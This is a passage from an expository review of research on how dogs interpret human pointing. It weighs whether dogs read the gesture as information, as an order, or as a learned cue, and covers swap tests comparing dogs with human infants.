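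Grassmann and colleagues conclude that the dogs took pointing as a loose spatial directive to go to part of the row, and used the word to decide what to fetch. Betsy's results fit this. She found the unfamiliar toy in only 2 of 11 trials when she heard a new word without a point, but in 6 of 11 when the experimenter pointed right beside it. But a dog that uses pointing to narrow its search is treating it more as information than as a command, so the experiment is better evidence that dogs take pointing to be about a place than that they take it as an order. Even the evidence about place is mixed. When the experimenter said a new word and pointed at one of two unfamiliar toys lying side by side, Paddy fetched that toy in 9 of 12 trials and Betsy in 7. Both owners had also taught words without pointing, so other dogs might weigh words and pointing differently.

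### Why a dog would keep this reading

A dog that takes every point as "go there" is following a simple rule that works in almost every situation. The rule leads it to the biscuit under the sofa, the toy its owner wants, and its bed at night. Often the dog is also right about what the person means, because people do order dogs to go places. Mitchell (2018) describes dogs in the two-container task as seeming to treat pointing as a strong suggestion and sometimes as a command, which is roughly how many owners use it.

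To revise the rule, a dog would need experiences that are more probable if the person is informing it than if the person is commanding it. Suppose, for illustration, that a dog favours the directive reading by nine to one and then has an experience that is three times as probable under the informative reading. The odds fall to three to one, and a second such experience makes them even. A dog could therefore keep a wrong reading for life without being stubborn, if it never met clear counterexamples.

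Dogs probably encounter few counterexamples to the idea that gestures are orders in ordinary life. An owner who points out a squirrel is unlikely to mind whether the dog looks at it or runs towards it. An owner whose dog goes to the wrong spot usually points again or picks up the toy, which solves the problem without showing the dog what the first gesture meant. And if a dog never considers that a gesture might be meant to inform it, even clear counterexamples might only convince it that this person gives confusing orders.

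### Does it matter who is pointing?

Kaminski and Nitzschner cite a 2009 study by Elgier and colleagues in which dogs followed certain cues more readily from their owner than from a stranger. They suggest that the owner's authority made the signals stronger commands. But dogs also have more reason to trust information from a person who has fed them for years, so the informative reading predicts the same difference.

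Other evidence suggests that authority matters less. The dogs in Kirchhofer and colleagues' experiment obeyed a stranger, and *How Dogs Perceive Humans and How Humans Should Treat Their Pet Dogs* describes a study in which dogs followed children's pointing as often as adults'. Neither result refutes the directive reading, since dogs may not rank people as people do. But if the reading fits both dogs obeying owners more than strangers and dogs obeying everyone equally, evidence about authority can't support it much.

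Tone of voice is a more serious problem for the claim that dogs take all gestures as orders, because the dogs in Scheider and colleagues' experiment may have taken only the commanding "da!" as an order.

Supporters of the directive reading also cite a 2003 study by Szetei and colleagues, in which dogs followed a pointing gesture to a container they could have known was empty.

### Do dogs inform people?

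Dogs show people where things are by looking back and forth between the person and a hiding place. Kaminski, Neumann and colleagues (2011), in *Dogs, Canis familiaris, communicate with humans to request but not to inform*, found that dogs did this reliably only when they wanted the object themselves. If dogs also gave people information just to be helpful, it would be odd to claim that they can't recognise help when they receive it.

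Piotti and Kaminski (2016) re-examined this question in *Do Dogs Provide Information Helpfully?* An experimenter wrote in a notepad while a dog watched, then left the room. A helper hid the notepad in one box and a dog toy in another, and the experimenter came back, pen in hand, asking "Where is it?" On other trials, the helper hid a stapler, which the experimenter had never used, instead of the notepad. The 24 dogs looked back and forth between the experimenter and the toy's box more often than between her and the other box, so they put their own interest first. But dogs that had watched the writing more closely looked longer at the box with the notepad and for less time at the box with the stapler.

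In a second experiment, there was no toy to distract the dogs. The helper hid either the notepad or the stapler in one of three boxes, with 24 dogs in each group. Nearly all the dogs looked back and forth between the experimenter and the right box, and they did so about equally often for both objects. But they looked longest at the right box when it held the notepad and the experimenter was talking to them.

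Piotti and Kaminski say that their results neither demonstrate nor rule out a motive to inform. "Where is it?" may have sounded to the dogs like an order to find something, which would explain why they pointed out a stapler that nobody wanted. It wouldn't explain why they looked longer at the notepad, though they may have done so because they had seen the experimenter handle it. Looking time is also hard to measure reliably. In the second experiment, two people who scored the same videos agreed only moderately on how long the dogs looked at the right box.

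Even if dogs clearly failed to inform people, that wouldn't show how they understand human gestures, because an animal may understand help that it never gives. Nor would it show how much a dog must understand to obey. Under Kaminski and Nitzschner's model, a dog could follow an "order" without any idea that a person wants something.

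## The view that dogs learn cues without modelling intentions

A dog may follow a gesture without taking it as an order or having any idea that the person wants something. It may just have learned that food tends to turn up where hands go. The psychologists Monique Udell, Nicole Dorey and Clive Wynne make the best-known case for this view. Such a dog learns how likely a reward is after a certain movement, rather than inferring a person's likely goal from their behaviour. If it then looks for food in the wrong place, it hasn't misread the person's intention, because it has no model of what people want.

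### Clever Hans

A horse called Clever Hans became famous in Berlin in the early 1900s for appearing to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans reliably got the answer right only if he could see somebody who knew it. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and their heads jerked up a little when the count reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Nobody made these movements on purpose, and Pfungst found it hard to stop making them even after he had worked out what was happening.

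Hans was better at noticing small movements than the people who tested him. But he didn't need to understand numbers or know that the questioner hoped he would stop at seven.

Ivan Pavlov complained that even an experimenter who tried to keep still gave the dog signals by blinking, breathing and shifting posture (quoted in Udell, Dorey and Wynne, 2010, *What did domestication do to dogs*). Dogs can therefore learn from a great deal of human movement, even when people don't mean to teach them anything.

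### Povinelli's logical problem

Pfungst could hide the questioner to show that Hans relied on visible cues, but most cases are harder to settle. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli, who studied chimpanzees, argued that whenever we can explain an animal's actions by saying that it reads minds, we can also explain them by saying that it reads behaviour. This is known as the logical problem.

Dogs have been found to steal less forbidden food when their owner is watching. One dog might reason that because its owner's face is turned towards it, she can see it and will scold it for taking the food. Another might have learned only that people scold it when their faces are turned towards it. The first dog can't directly observe that its owner sees it, so it has to infer this from the direction of her face, which is the same cue the second dog uses. Both dogs therefore expect to be scolded. An experimenter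 can add blindfolds or buckets, but these are visible too, so the second dog can learn about them.

The argument shows that this sort of experiment can't settle the matter, not that animals only read behaviour, and it would apply just as well to a two-year-old. The psychologist Andrew Whiten suggested looking at how efficiently an animal organises what it learns. Suppose that six movements can each call for any of five responses, depending on the situation. An animal that learns every pairing separately needs 30 links, while one that treats all six movements as signs of one underlying state needs 11, six into that state and five out of it. Povinelli could reply that this state may be a general category of behaviour rather than something mental, but the accounts with and without such a state at least predict different amounts of learning.

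### How a dog could learn the cues

Udell and colleagues think dogs need two kinds of experience, an idea they call the Two Stage Hypothesis. A puppy first has to accept people as companions, during a sensitive period that lasts about 16 weeks in dogs but only about three in wolves. It also has to learn that people's limbs help it find things, which it can do at any age. Dogs have many chances to learn this because people use their hands to put down food bowls, hold out treats and throw toys. Each time, the dog gets what it wants by going to the hand or beyond it.

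Dogs learn such things quickly. In studies that Udell and colleagues review, pet dogs learned to gaze at their owner's face for food after as few as three rewards. Dogs that followed their owner's points learned, in fewer than 30 rewarded trials, to go to the container the owner wasn't pointing at. The second result is evidence against the idea that following a point is a fixed reflex. It is weaker evidence against the view that dogs understand messages, because a dog that understood pointing could also learn that this person points at the wrong container.

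In *Point Topography and Within-Session Learning*, Udell, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed each of 72 inexperienced pet dogs one of nine kinds of point. When the finger touched the container or came within 10 centimetres of it, 45 of 48 dogs chose correctly on at least eight trials out of ten. When the finger stopped 50 centimetres away, only 12 of 24 did. The hardest kind to follow was a distant point that the experimenter withdrew before the dog could choose.

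Another 16 dogs saw all nine kinds of gesture. Those that worked up from the easiest averaged 7.9 out of 10 on the hardest, while those that began with the hardest averaged 4.4 on it. So a dog that seems to understand a new gesture at once may have practised on similar ones. But people also get better at unfamiliar gestures with practice, and they may be learning what the gestures mean.

Udell and colleagues argue that dogs need nothing more than this to follow pointing. Even if that is right, dogs may still do more than they need to, and evidence of fast learning can't rule that out by itself.

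### Wolves, pets and shelter dogs

The Two Stage Hypothesis predicts that wolves raised among people should follow points and that dogs with little experience of people should not. In *Wolves outperform dogs in following human social cues* (2008), Udell's team tested this with a brief, distant point. Wolves raised among people and in daily contact with them followed it without training, as did pet dogs tested indoors. Pet dogs tested outdoors and shelter dogs did not. According to the University of Florida's *Wolves show scientists are barking up the wrong tree* (2008), the wolves and pets had similar average scores, but more individual wolves succeeded, and Wynne said the wolves were "arguably" better.

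In 2002, Hare and colleagues had found that wolves did worse than dogs. But those wolves were outdoors behind a fence, while the dogs were indoors with nothing in the way. When Udell's team put a fence between pet dogs and the experimenter, the dogs' scores dropped by a similar amount.

In *The domestication hypothesis for dogs' skills with human communication* (2010), Hare, Rosati and colleagues objected to the 2008 study, partly because of its scoring. Udell's team counted a trial as an error when the dog approached neither container, whereas researchers usually repeat such trials until the dog chooses. Suppose a dog goes to the right container five times out of ten, goes to the wrong one once and stays put four times. Udell's method gives it 50%, which looks like guessing. Leaving out the four trials without a choice raises its score to 83%. So the shelter dogs may have been shy or uninterested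 rather than bad at following pointing gestures.

Udell and colleagues defend their method by arguing that dogs learn quickly. A dog that sees the same point three times before it moves has had two extra looks at it, and a score based only on its choices does not reflect this. That is a fair concern, but their method also changes the score a dog would get if it ignored the point. In the first 2013 experiment, dogs averaged two correct choices in six trials without a point, because many approached neither container. If a dog that ignores the point scores 33%, a dog that scores 50% may well be following it. The baseline is uncertain, since a point may prompt a dog to approach a container when it otherwise would not, so it is safer to report wrong choices and non-choices separately.

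Later experiments show how much this matters. Clark and Leavens (2019), in *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions*, put pet dogs inside a child's playpen, and in one of their two experiments the dogs did no better than chance. In *The performance of domestic dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) on two versions* (2021), they tested 12 more dogs this way. The dogs got 38 of 48 trials right when the cups were 60 centimetres apart, but only 22 of 48 when they were 2.5 metres apart. When dogs failed at the larger distance, they mostly chose neither cup. Most never chose the wrong one, so the lower score doesn't suggest guessing, even though it is close to half.

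Hare and colleagues also found that the shelter dogs they tested could follow a point. However, Osborne and Mulcahy (2019) note in *Reassessing shelter dogs’ use of human communicative cues* that Hare's team used a much easier point, close to the container, so the hand itself may have attracted the dogs. Udell's team had also found that shelter dogs could follow a close point that stayed in place. About 93% of them failed at first with the brief, distant point, but shelter dogs can learn to follow difficult gestures, often in fewer than 15 trials.

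These results suggest that experience matters a great deal, which is evidence against the claim that domestication alone gave dogs their skill. They are much weaker evidence about what dogs understand. Children also need experience before they can follow pointing, but this doesn't show that children only learn cues. A wolf that grew up with people could have learned that hands predict food, or something about what people want.

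### Unfair comparisons with apes

Comparisons between dogs and apes have similar problems. Clark, Elsherif and Leavens (2019), in *Ontogeny vs. Phylogeny in Primate/Canid Comparisons*, pooled 71 studies covering 2,064 dogs and 470 apes and monkeys. They classed 91% of the dogs, but only 6% of the primates, as having close daily contact with people. Experimenters tested 99% of the primates through a barrier, usually a cage, but less than 1% of the dogs. Clark and colleagues conclude that these studies can't show that domestication gave dogs a special social skill.

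Some of the differences worked against the dogs, though. Experimenters used distant points more often with dogs (74% of points, against 16% with primates) and also used brief points more often (45% against 7%). Both kinds are usually harder for dogs. Clark and colleagues say that the gap between species disappears when the animals have similar histories and take similar tests, but their data allow few such comparisons. Only three of the primates, all infant chimpanzees, took the test without a barrier. The review shows that the comparisons were unfair, but a fair comparison might still favour dogs.

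### What ManyDogs changed

The ManyDogs study bears more directly on what dogs understand. Its dogs scored 53% with ostensive cues and 52% without. The researchers had said in advance that equal scores could mean that dogs had learned to associate the gesture with a reward. In a pilot, 61 dogs had scored 60% with ostensive cues and 53% without. In the main study, there was a difference at only one of the 20 sites, and the evidence favoured no difference by roughly 30 to one.

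ManyDogs Project and colleagues don't claim that this result supports the learning view. Dogs that had learned to expect treats where people point should have followed the points strongly, but these dogs barely followed them. They also didn't improve over the eight trials in each condition, although every correct choice earned food. That fits poorly with the results of Udell's team, who had seen dogs learn unfamiliar gestures within ten trials.

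The study is stronger evidence against the claim that dogs readily follow almost any human point. In the studies that Clark and colleagues pooled, the typical dog did no better than chance with points across the body like this one, but did better when the experimenter used the arm on the same side as the container. Yet two earlier studies used a similar point, with the finger four times as far from the cup, and found success rates of about 70%. Journals' preference for positive results may have inflated the earlier figures. The ManyDogs sample may also have been unusual, since 235 of the 704 dogs that started didn't finish, and many research groups found their dogs more anxious than before the pandemic.

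### Dogs that live on the street

Free-ranging dogs have no owner to train them. *Assessing Gaze and Pointing* (Nandi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested 352 of them in towns across West Bengal, India. A stranger stood behind two covered bowls, called the dog and held a pose until it approached. When she pointed and looked at the same bowl, about 37 of 50 dogs went to that bowl first. When she only pointed or only looked, the dogs had no reliable preference, though groups of about 50 are too small to reveal a weak one.

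The dogs couldn't have learned the cue during the test, because each dog got only one choice. But they live by scavenging, begging and taking handouts, so they had probably learned a good deal about people who point and look. Friendly dogs were more likely than anxious ones to complete the warm-up, but they chose no more accurately. If friendliness is a fair measure of accepting people as companions, the Two Stage Hypothesis predicts that the friendly dogs would be more accurate. However, many of the most fearful dogs had probably dropped out before the test.

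### First trials and intended gestures

Critics of the learning view often point out that dogs succeed on their first trial. The ManyDogs researchers cite a 2011 study by Pettersson and colleagues in which a person pointed while speaking in a cooperative tone, and 15 of 20 dogs chose correctly the first time. Twenty dogs choosing at random would do that well only about 2% of the time. Learning during the test can't explain this result, but earlier learning at home could. Puppies have had less time to learn, but Udell and colleagues note that puppies form associations as readily as adult dogs by three weeks of age. A reanalysis by Wynne, Udell and Lord also found that six-week-old puppies improved between the first and second halves of a pointing test.

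Cue learning less easily explains why dogs follow intended gestures more than similar movements. They followed a real point but not a person checking her watch, and a pretend throw didn't lead them to the food. Supporters of the learning view can say that dogs learn combinations of cues, such as eye contact followed by an outstretched arm. This is plausible, because people rarely check their watch to show a dog where food is. But if supporters add a new combination every time dogs pass another control, the account no longer predicts anything.

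### What a list of cues could not do

A dog that has only learned a list of cues can respond only to those cues or similar ones. An animal that models intentions should also understand some movements that have never led to a reward, if it has other evidence of what the person is trying to do. The rope-and-bucket experiment by Moore and colleagues tested roughly this. Two-year-olds passed and dogs failed, which is some of the better evidence for the learning view.

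Whiten's point about economy suggests another test. An experimenter could teach a dog to fetch a certain toy when it hears an unfamiliar sound. If the dog has learned that the sound means the experimenter wants the toy, it should also show her where the toy is when it can't reach the toy itself, and stop trying to fetch the toy once she has it. A dog that had learned only to fetch at the sound would need separate training for each of these behaviours.

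Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist, proposed a test of whether animals understand seeing that avoids the logical problem, and Povinelli later supported a similar one. The animal first tries on two pairs of goggles of different colours, one at a time, and finds that it can see through only one of them. Then it meets two people, each wearing one of the pairs. It has never watched anyone act in either pair, so it can only tell which person to beg from by drawing on its own experience of seeing.

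In a similar test for intentions, a dog might first discover that blue boxes are stuck shut and yellow ones open with a nudge. One person then pushes at a blue box with sausage inside and fails to open it. Another makes the same movements at a yellow box, which an assistant has secretly locked. Later, away from the boxes, the dog chooses which person to approach. If it has learned only what boxes do, it should have no preference or prefer the person it saw with a yellow box, because yellow boxes have given it food. If it infers that only the first person was trying to get the sausage out, it should approach that person.

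## Whether a pointed finger means a place or an object

A dog that takes a point to mean "go there" and a dog that takes it to mean "that toy" behave alike until the toy moves. The swap test, which moves the toy, is the most direct test so far of whether dogs make a systematic mistake about pointing. Researchers test AI systems in much the same way, by separating two goals that coincided in training.

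### The swap test

The experimenter points at one of two toys, say a ball on the left with a rope on the right, and then swaps them while the dog watches. A dog that then goes right has chosen the toy that was pointed at, and one that goes left has chosen the place. The dog saw the swap, so it has no reason to think the ball is still on the left.

The three views of what dogs understand lead to different expectations, especially if the experimenter addresses some dogs and not others.

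| View | After the person calls the dog's name | After the person only claps |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs understand pointing as people do | Mostly the toy | No strong preference |
| Dogs take pointing as an order to go somewhere | Mostly the place | No strong preference |
| Dogs have learned to go where hands point | Mostly the place | Mostly the place |

These are loose predictions, because an order can also concern a toy and friendly information can also concern a place.

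In the 2015 study *What or where*, the 24 dogs that the experimenter called by name and looked at before pointing tended to go to the old spot. Another 24, whose attention the experimenter got by clapping, chose at chance.

Habit alone doesn't easily explain this. If dogs had only learned from thrown balls and dropped biscuits to run wherever an arm points, without any idea of what the person intends, both groups should have run to the old spot. The pointing and the switching of the toys were the same in both groups, yet only the dogs that someone had addressed ran there. Tauzin, Csík and colleagues conclude that dogs take a point to refer to a direction or location, but only when ostensive cues indicate that the person means to communicate.

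A more elaborate habit could still explain this, since dogs may have learned to follow an arm only after hearing their name. Or the name may just make a dog watch more closely. Tauzin, Csík and colleagues (2015), in *The order of ostensive and referential signals affects dogs' responsiveness*, found that the order of the two signals matters. It would matter if dogs take their name as a sign that a message is coming, but also if the name only gets their attention, because a dog that isn't yet looking when the arm moves will miss the gesture.

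Another difficulty is that the experimenter moved the toys deliberately. If a host points at the left of two mugs and then swaps them, a guest might reasonably wonder which one to take. Most people would probably say the mug the host pointed at, but the test needs a human benchmark before anyone can call the dogs' choice a mistake.

### Expecting a person to want the same thing

A dog could misunderstand people's messages and still be good at working out their goals. In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward published her test of whether infants can work out people's goals.

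An infant watches a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys, say a teddy bear rather than a ball, until the infant's interest drops, which psychologists call habituation. The toys then change places. In later trials, the person reaches either along the old path to the ball or along a new path to the bear. Infants tend to look longer at things they didn't expect, so an infant who thought the person wanted the bear should look longer when the person reaches for the ball, even though the arm moves just as before. Six- and nine-month-olds do this. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) note that researchers have since extended the test to agents that approach an object with their whole body instead of reaching for it.

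Like the swap test, Woodward's test switches the objects' positions, but the observer only has to predict what somebody else will do, without choosing anything or receiving a message.

In *Do Domestic Dogs Understand Human Actions as Goal-Directed?*, Marshall-Pescini, Ceretta and Prato-Previde (2014) ran a live version with dogs in Milan. A woman came into the room, crouched beside either a globe or a watering can, and touched it for up to 12 seconds, stopping sooner if the dog looked away for more than two seconds. She never addressed the dog. The typical dog needed nine visits to lose interest. The experimenter then swapped the objects while the dog was out of the room.

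The 19 dogs in this group looked for 6.5 seconds on average when the woman touched the other object in the old place, and for 3.9 seconds when she touched the old object in its new place. It seems they had expected her to touch the same object again, which infants also expect. Another 21 dogs watched a black box that a hidden experimenter pushed with a stick. These dogs looked for 4.1 seconds when the box went to the other object and 5.6 seconds when it took a new path, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

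This is the best evidence that dogs can attribute an object goal to a person, but it isn't very strong. The dogs' looking times on the first trial of each kind, 6.9 and 5.9 seconds, did not differ reliably, so the effect depends on averaging over three trials. Dogs also like new things, which might explain the result. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues reply that dogs drawn to novelty should have shown the same effect with the box. That's fair, but a dog may have learned that people do more interesting things with new objects than boxes do. Few dogs went to investigate either object afterwards, which counts a little against the idea that they were hoping for a treat or a game.

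### Copying the place

When dogs have to act, however, they seem to favor place over object. In a 2016 experiment, Fugazza, Pogány and Miklósi tested dogs trained to copy a person's actions on command, using a method called Do as I Do. The dogs could copy an action on an object even after the object had moved. But when two objects swapped places between the demonstration and the command, the dogs tended to perform the action in the same place as the person had, on whichever object was now there.

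Dogs can follow an object to a new place, at least when they are copying somebody, but they favour location when object and location conflict. In Bayesian terms, this looks more like a low prior for the object than a hypothesis space that excludes objects.

A dog can understand a place as a turn to the left or as a spot beside the door, and in most swap tests the two coincide. Fugazza, Mongillo and Marinelli (2016), in *Sex differences in the acquisition of spatial information from human demonstrators*, tested 15 dogs that had learned to copy people. The dogs generally preferred to remember the place by its surroundings rather than by the position of their own bodies, although the males were more flexible. If pointing works in the same way, "go there" describes the dogs' reading better than "go that way".

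The findings of the copying experiment and the Milan experiment can both be right. The dogs in Milan only had to predict a stranger's next move, whereas the copying dogs had just received a command and had to decide what to do themselves. A dog might know that a woman keeps going back to her watering can and still assume that any command it receives is about a place. It would then be misunderstanding what people tell it, but it could still understand fairly well what they want.

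### Where dogs look first

Lonardo, Völter and colleagues (2024) expected dogs to track the object, as the dogs in Milan had. They trained dogs in Vienna to rest their heads on a support in front of a screen so that a camera could follow their eyes. They tested 21 dogs across two experiments.

In the first experiment, 13 dogs saw a film, shot from above, of a hand or a mechanical claw grasping the same one of two toys three times. The toys then changed places, and the hand or claw stopped halfway between them. An observer that expects the hand to go for the same toy again should look at that toy before the hand reaches it. The dogs mostly looked at whichever toy was higher on the screen.

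The second experiment used slower films, with the toys on the left and right. A person walked up to one of them and kicked it, or a box that seemed to move by itself bumped into it. After the swap, but before the person moved, 11 of the 19 dogs looked at one of the toys. Eight looked first at the toy in the old place and three at the toy the person had kicked. If the dogs were looking at random, a split at least that uneven would turn up more than one time in five. With the box, eight dogs looked first at the toy in the old place and eight at the toy the box had bumped into.

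The dogs' pupils gave a slightly different result. Pupils widen with surprise, and the dogs' were wider when the person or box took a new path to the old toy than when it took the old path to the new toy. This suggests that the dogs had expected it to return to the same place. However, a change of path is also more noticeable than a change of toy, and Lonardo and colleagues think the dogs may have been responding to that.

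The lack of a preference in the dogs' first looks means little. The researchers calculated that their sample was probably too small for the test to detect even a large effect. The dogs also rarely looked ahead, and they saw only three demonstrations, whereas the typical dog in Milan had seen nine. The study neither confirms the Milan result nor does much to refute it, and it adds modest evidence that dogs take a pointed finger to mean a place.

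### Does a dog need hands?

Lonardo and colleagues suggest that dogs may lack experience of doing these things themselves, since they have never grasped a toy with a hand or kicked a ball as a person does. On this account, observers learn the purpose of reaching by reaching for things. Three-month-old infants, who can't yet reach for objects, also show no preference in Woodward's test. They start to expect a person to keep reaching for the same object once they have learned to reach, or after they have practised with Velcro mittens that toys stick to.

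*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) gives good reason to doubt this. The researchers ran five experiments with 117 three-month-old infants. In the first, a person always reached for the same toy in the same place, so the infants couldn't tell whether the toy or the place mattered. After the toys switched places, the infants looked for 22 seconds whichever toy the person reached for.

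In other experiments, the infants got clearer evidence. Those who saw a person reach for the same toy in two different places came to expect her to go for that toy. Those who saw her reach to the same place for two different toys came to expect her to return to that place. None of these infants could reach for anything themselves, yet they could infer either goal. In the ambiguous case, they lacked a strong prior in favour of objects.

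The motor explanation also fits the dogs poorly. Dogs bump into things themselves, yet their pupils reacted to the bumping box much as they did to the kicking person. The dogs in Milan also had no more experience of using hands than those in Vienna. First-hand experience may still help, perhaps by teaching the observer that people usually reach for objects rather than places. But an animal could also learn this by watching people, as pet dogs do every day.

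### A preference for places in general

Dogs may favour places for reasons that have nothing to do with people. In *Cognitive and sensory capacity each contribute to the canine spatial bias*, Iotchev, Bognár and colleagues (2024) studied how quickly 82 dogs learned which plates had food on them. The dogs saw one plate at a time. In the place task, the experimenter put a blue plate on the left or the right, and only one side ever had food. In the object task, the plate was always in the middle, and it was either small, round and white or larger, black and rectangular. Only one of these two plates ever had food, and which one depended on the dog. Dogs passed when their slowest recent run to a plate with food was faster than their recent runs to empty plates.

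To measure the bias, the researchers divided the number of trials a dog needed in the object task by the number it needed in the place task. A dog that took 30 trials to learn about the plate and 20 to learn about the side would score 1.5. The dogs generally learned about places faster, both in the original tasks and after the researchers reversed the rule by putting the food on the plate or side that used to be empty.

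One possible reason is eyesight. Dogs with short heads have sharper vision in the centre of the visual field than dogs with long heads, and they showed less bias in the original task. In the reversed task, which is harder for dogs, head shape made no detectable difference, but dogs that had done better on other cognitive tests showed less bias. Iotchev and colleagues conclude that poor eyesight alone doesn't explain the bias and that more capable dogs overcome it more easily.

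The evidence for the overall bias is convincing, but the findings behind the explanation need to be replicated. The links with head shape and cognitive ability each appeared in only one of the two tasks, and only among dogs that had started with the object task. Head shape is also an imperfect proxy for eyesight, because short-headed dogs' brains differ from those of other dogs too.

These results make the swap test harder to interpret, because nobody pointed at the plates or tried to tell the dogs anything. If dogs generally notice and remember places better than objects, a dog may go to the old spot after someone points without having any particular belief about what pointing is for. It would still misread a person who meant the toy, but the cause would be which features of a scene stand out to it, a part of its conceptual background that it uses for everything.

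The same tendency may make it harder for dogs to learn words. In *Do Domestic Dogs Learn Words Based on Humans' Referential Behaviour?*, three of four dogs couldn't use a person's gestures to work out which object the person meant. The fourth sometimes could, but it may have taken the gestures to indicate a bucket, and connected them with the object only because the object was inside.

Until recently, researchers could treat this bias as a difference between dogs and people. Iotchev and colleagues wrote that human infants don't have it, and their university told the public much the same in *The way dogs see the world* (2023).

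### Infants go to the place too

A second paper, *What or where* (Tauzin, Srdoc and Mueller, 2025), reports the swap test with 14-month-olds. Tauzin also led the experiment with dogs. Each infant sat on a parent's lap at a table. The experimenter looked at the infant, said its name in the sing-song voice that adults use with babies, and put down two soft toys, a white seal and a brown sloth. She turned to one of them and pointed at it for two or three seconds. Then she took hold of both toys, slowly crossed her arms to swap their places, and said "Now it's your turn!" The infant got to play with whichever toy it chose.

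In a second experiment, she wore opaque sunglasses, spoke as she would to an adult and didn't use the infant's name. In a third, she addressed the infant as in the first and also named the toy she was pointing at, calling it a "Garme" or a "Blotte". Each experiment had 24 infants, with eight swap trials each.

The researchers scored each infant by subtracting the number of times it chose the indicated place from the number of times it chose the indicated toy, then dividing by the total. An infant that always chose the toy would score 1, and one that always chose the place would score −1.

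| What the experimenter did | Mean score | Approximate share of choices for the place | Infants who favoured the place, out of those with any preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed the infant | −0.173 | 59% | 15 of 18 |
| Did not address the infant | 0.027 | 49% | 7 of 16 |
| Addressed the infant and named the toy | −0.216 | 61% | 17 of 21 |

The infants showed a modest but reliable bias towards the place in both experiments in which she addressed them, and no such bias in the one in which she didn't. The dogs had shown the same pattern ten years earlier. Naming the toy didn't weaken the infants' bias, although a name would seem to refer to the toy rather than its place.

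Infants might know which toy the experimenter means but fail to stop themselves from reaching the way she pointed. Tauzin, Srdoc and Mueller argue that the infants should then have done the same when she wore sunglasses. They also doubt that the infants were just imitating her, since an infant that copies arm movements could have copied hers in the second experiment too. Both arguments are reasonable, but they have the same weakness as the comparison between calling and clapping. An experimenter who wears sunglasses and speaks in a flat voice may hold an infant's attention less well, and an inattentive infant will show fewer biases of any sort.

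The sample was also selective. The researchers kept 72 infants and excluded 97, of whom 80 had failed the warm-up. To pass, an infant had to choose the indicated toy twice in a row within eight trials, before any swapping began. An infant choosing at random would pass nearly four times in five, but one that always reached to the same side would never pass, because the experimenter alternated between pointing left and right. The warm-up alone can't have produced the bias, because the indicated toy was always in the indicated place, and the infants in the second experiment had passed it too. But the results include fewer than half of the infants who came to the lab, and the others may understand pointing differently.

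Earlier studies had suggested that infants take pointing to be about objects. In 2008, Yoon, Johnson and Csibra reported that nine-month-olds better remembered what an object looked like after somebody had pointed at it for them, but two later attempts to repeat the finding failed. In 2002, Woodward and Guajardo found that 12-month-olds expected a person who had kept pointing at a teddy bear to go on pointing at it after it swapped places with another toy. But the person's finger touched the bear, so the infants may have thought she was prodding it.

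Even the human result in the reaching version is less secure than it once seemed. Lonardo and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ganglmayer and colleagues, in which several laboratories repeated the test of where infants look before a hand arrives. The infants anticipated that the hand would follow its old path, not that it would go to the old object.

### The most relevant thing over there

Tauzin, Srdoc and Mueller think it unlikely that the infants understood the gesture to mean something as abstract as "the left side". They suggest that an infant may interpret a point as indicating the most relevant object in that direction. That object is the seal before the swap, but afterward the sloth is the only toy on that side, so the infant takes the sloth.

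This reading falls between the two that the swap test was designed to distinguish. The infant is interested in objects, as an adult would be, but uses the direction of the gesture to decide which one. Dogs might do the same. In the eye-tracking study by Völter and colleagues, dogs looked from the pointing hand to the bowl, which makes little sense if they took the gesture to mean only a spot on the floor. The two Border collies that Grassmann and colleagues tested also seemed to use the gesture to decide where to look and the word to decide what to take.

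To tell these interpretations apart, the experimenter could point at the ball, then move it to a third position, leaving its old spot empty and the rope in place. A dog that has understood "go there" should go to the empty spot. A dog looking for the most relevant thing in that direction should find nothing, and might search around or give up. Only a dog that has understood "that ball" has a clear reason to go to the third position, provided the ball and the rope are equally attractive.

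### An alien mind or an inexperienced one

The infant results seriously weaken the argument, natural before 2025, that dogs go to the old spot because they interpret people with concepts unlike ours. Fourteen-month-olds have human brains and human parents, so if they too choose the place, the choice can't be evidence of nonhuman concepts. Any observer may start with the place when a gesture gives little more than a direction. Most infants of that age also point at things themselves, so it is hard to attribute the bias to never having performed the action.

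The argument may still hold, because dogs and infants may make the same choice for different reasons, and nobody has yet compared them using the same toys, movements and method of swapping. Infants also grow into adults, who can understand a point as referring to a particular chair, a corner of the room or a kind of chair, depending on the conversation. If dogs keep choosing the place after a lifetime of being pointed at, while children stop, then the species differ in what they can learn from further evidence. But if most adults also choose the place, the dogs in the swap test weren't misreading the gesture.

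An extension of the experiment by Woo and colleagues would settle most of this. Lonardo and colleagues have already proposed showing dogs a person who keeps reaching for one object wherever it lies, or for one place whatever lies there, and then measuring how long the dogs look. A version with pointing could go further. One group of dogs would watch a person point at the same toy in many different places. An assistant would bring the toy each time, and the person would look pleased. A second group would watch the person point at the same place while the toys there changed, and look just as pleased with each toy. A third group would see the usual ambiguous pointing. All the dogs would then take the swap test with that person and two toys they had never seen, so that no dog could succeed just because it had learned to like a particular toy.

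If the first group followed the new toy to its new place, dogs would already have had the right hypothesis, that pointing can refer to an object, and needed only better evidence for it. If they still went to the old place after dozens of demonstrations, but human infants and adults given the same demonstrations did not, it would be much more plausible that dogs can't understand pointing as referring to an object regardless of where it is moved.

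## Whether dogs follow people against their own evidence

A dog that watches someone put a ball behind the right-hand screen doesn't need help to find it. If the person's behaviour still leads the dog to go left, the dog may trust its reading of the person more than what it saw, or it may have some other reason to go left. Dogs that treat gestures as information should ignore a gesture they know is mistaken, while dogs that treat them as orders might obey even when they know there is nothing to find. If dogs have only learned to follow cues, they should follow whichever cue has led to a reward more often.

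### A ball that moves from A to B

The psychologist Jean Piaget used the A-not-B task to study what infants understand about hidden objects. An experimenter hides a toy several times in one place, A, and each time lets the infant fetch it. The experimenter then hides the toy in another place, B, while the infant watches. Infants of about eight to ten months often still search at A.

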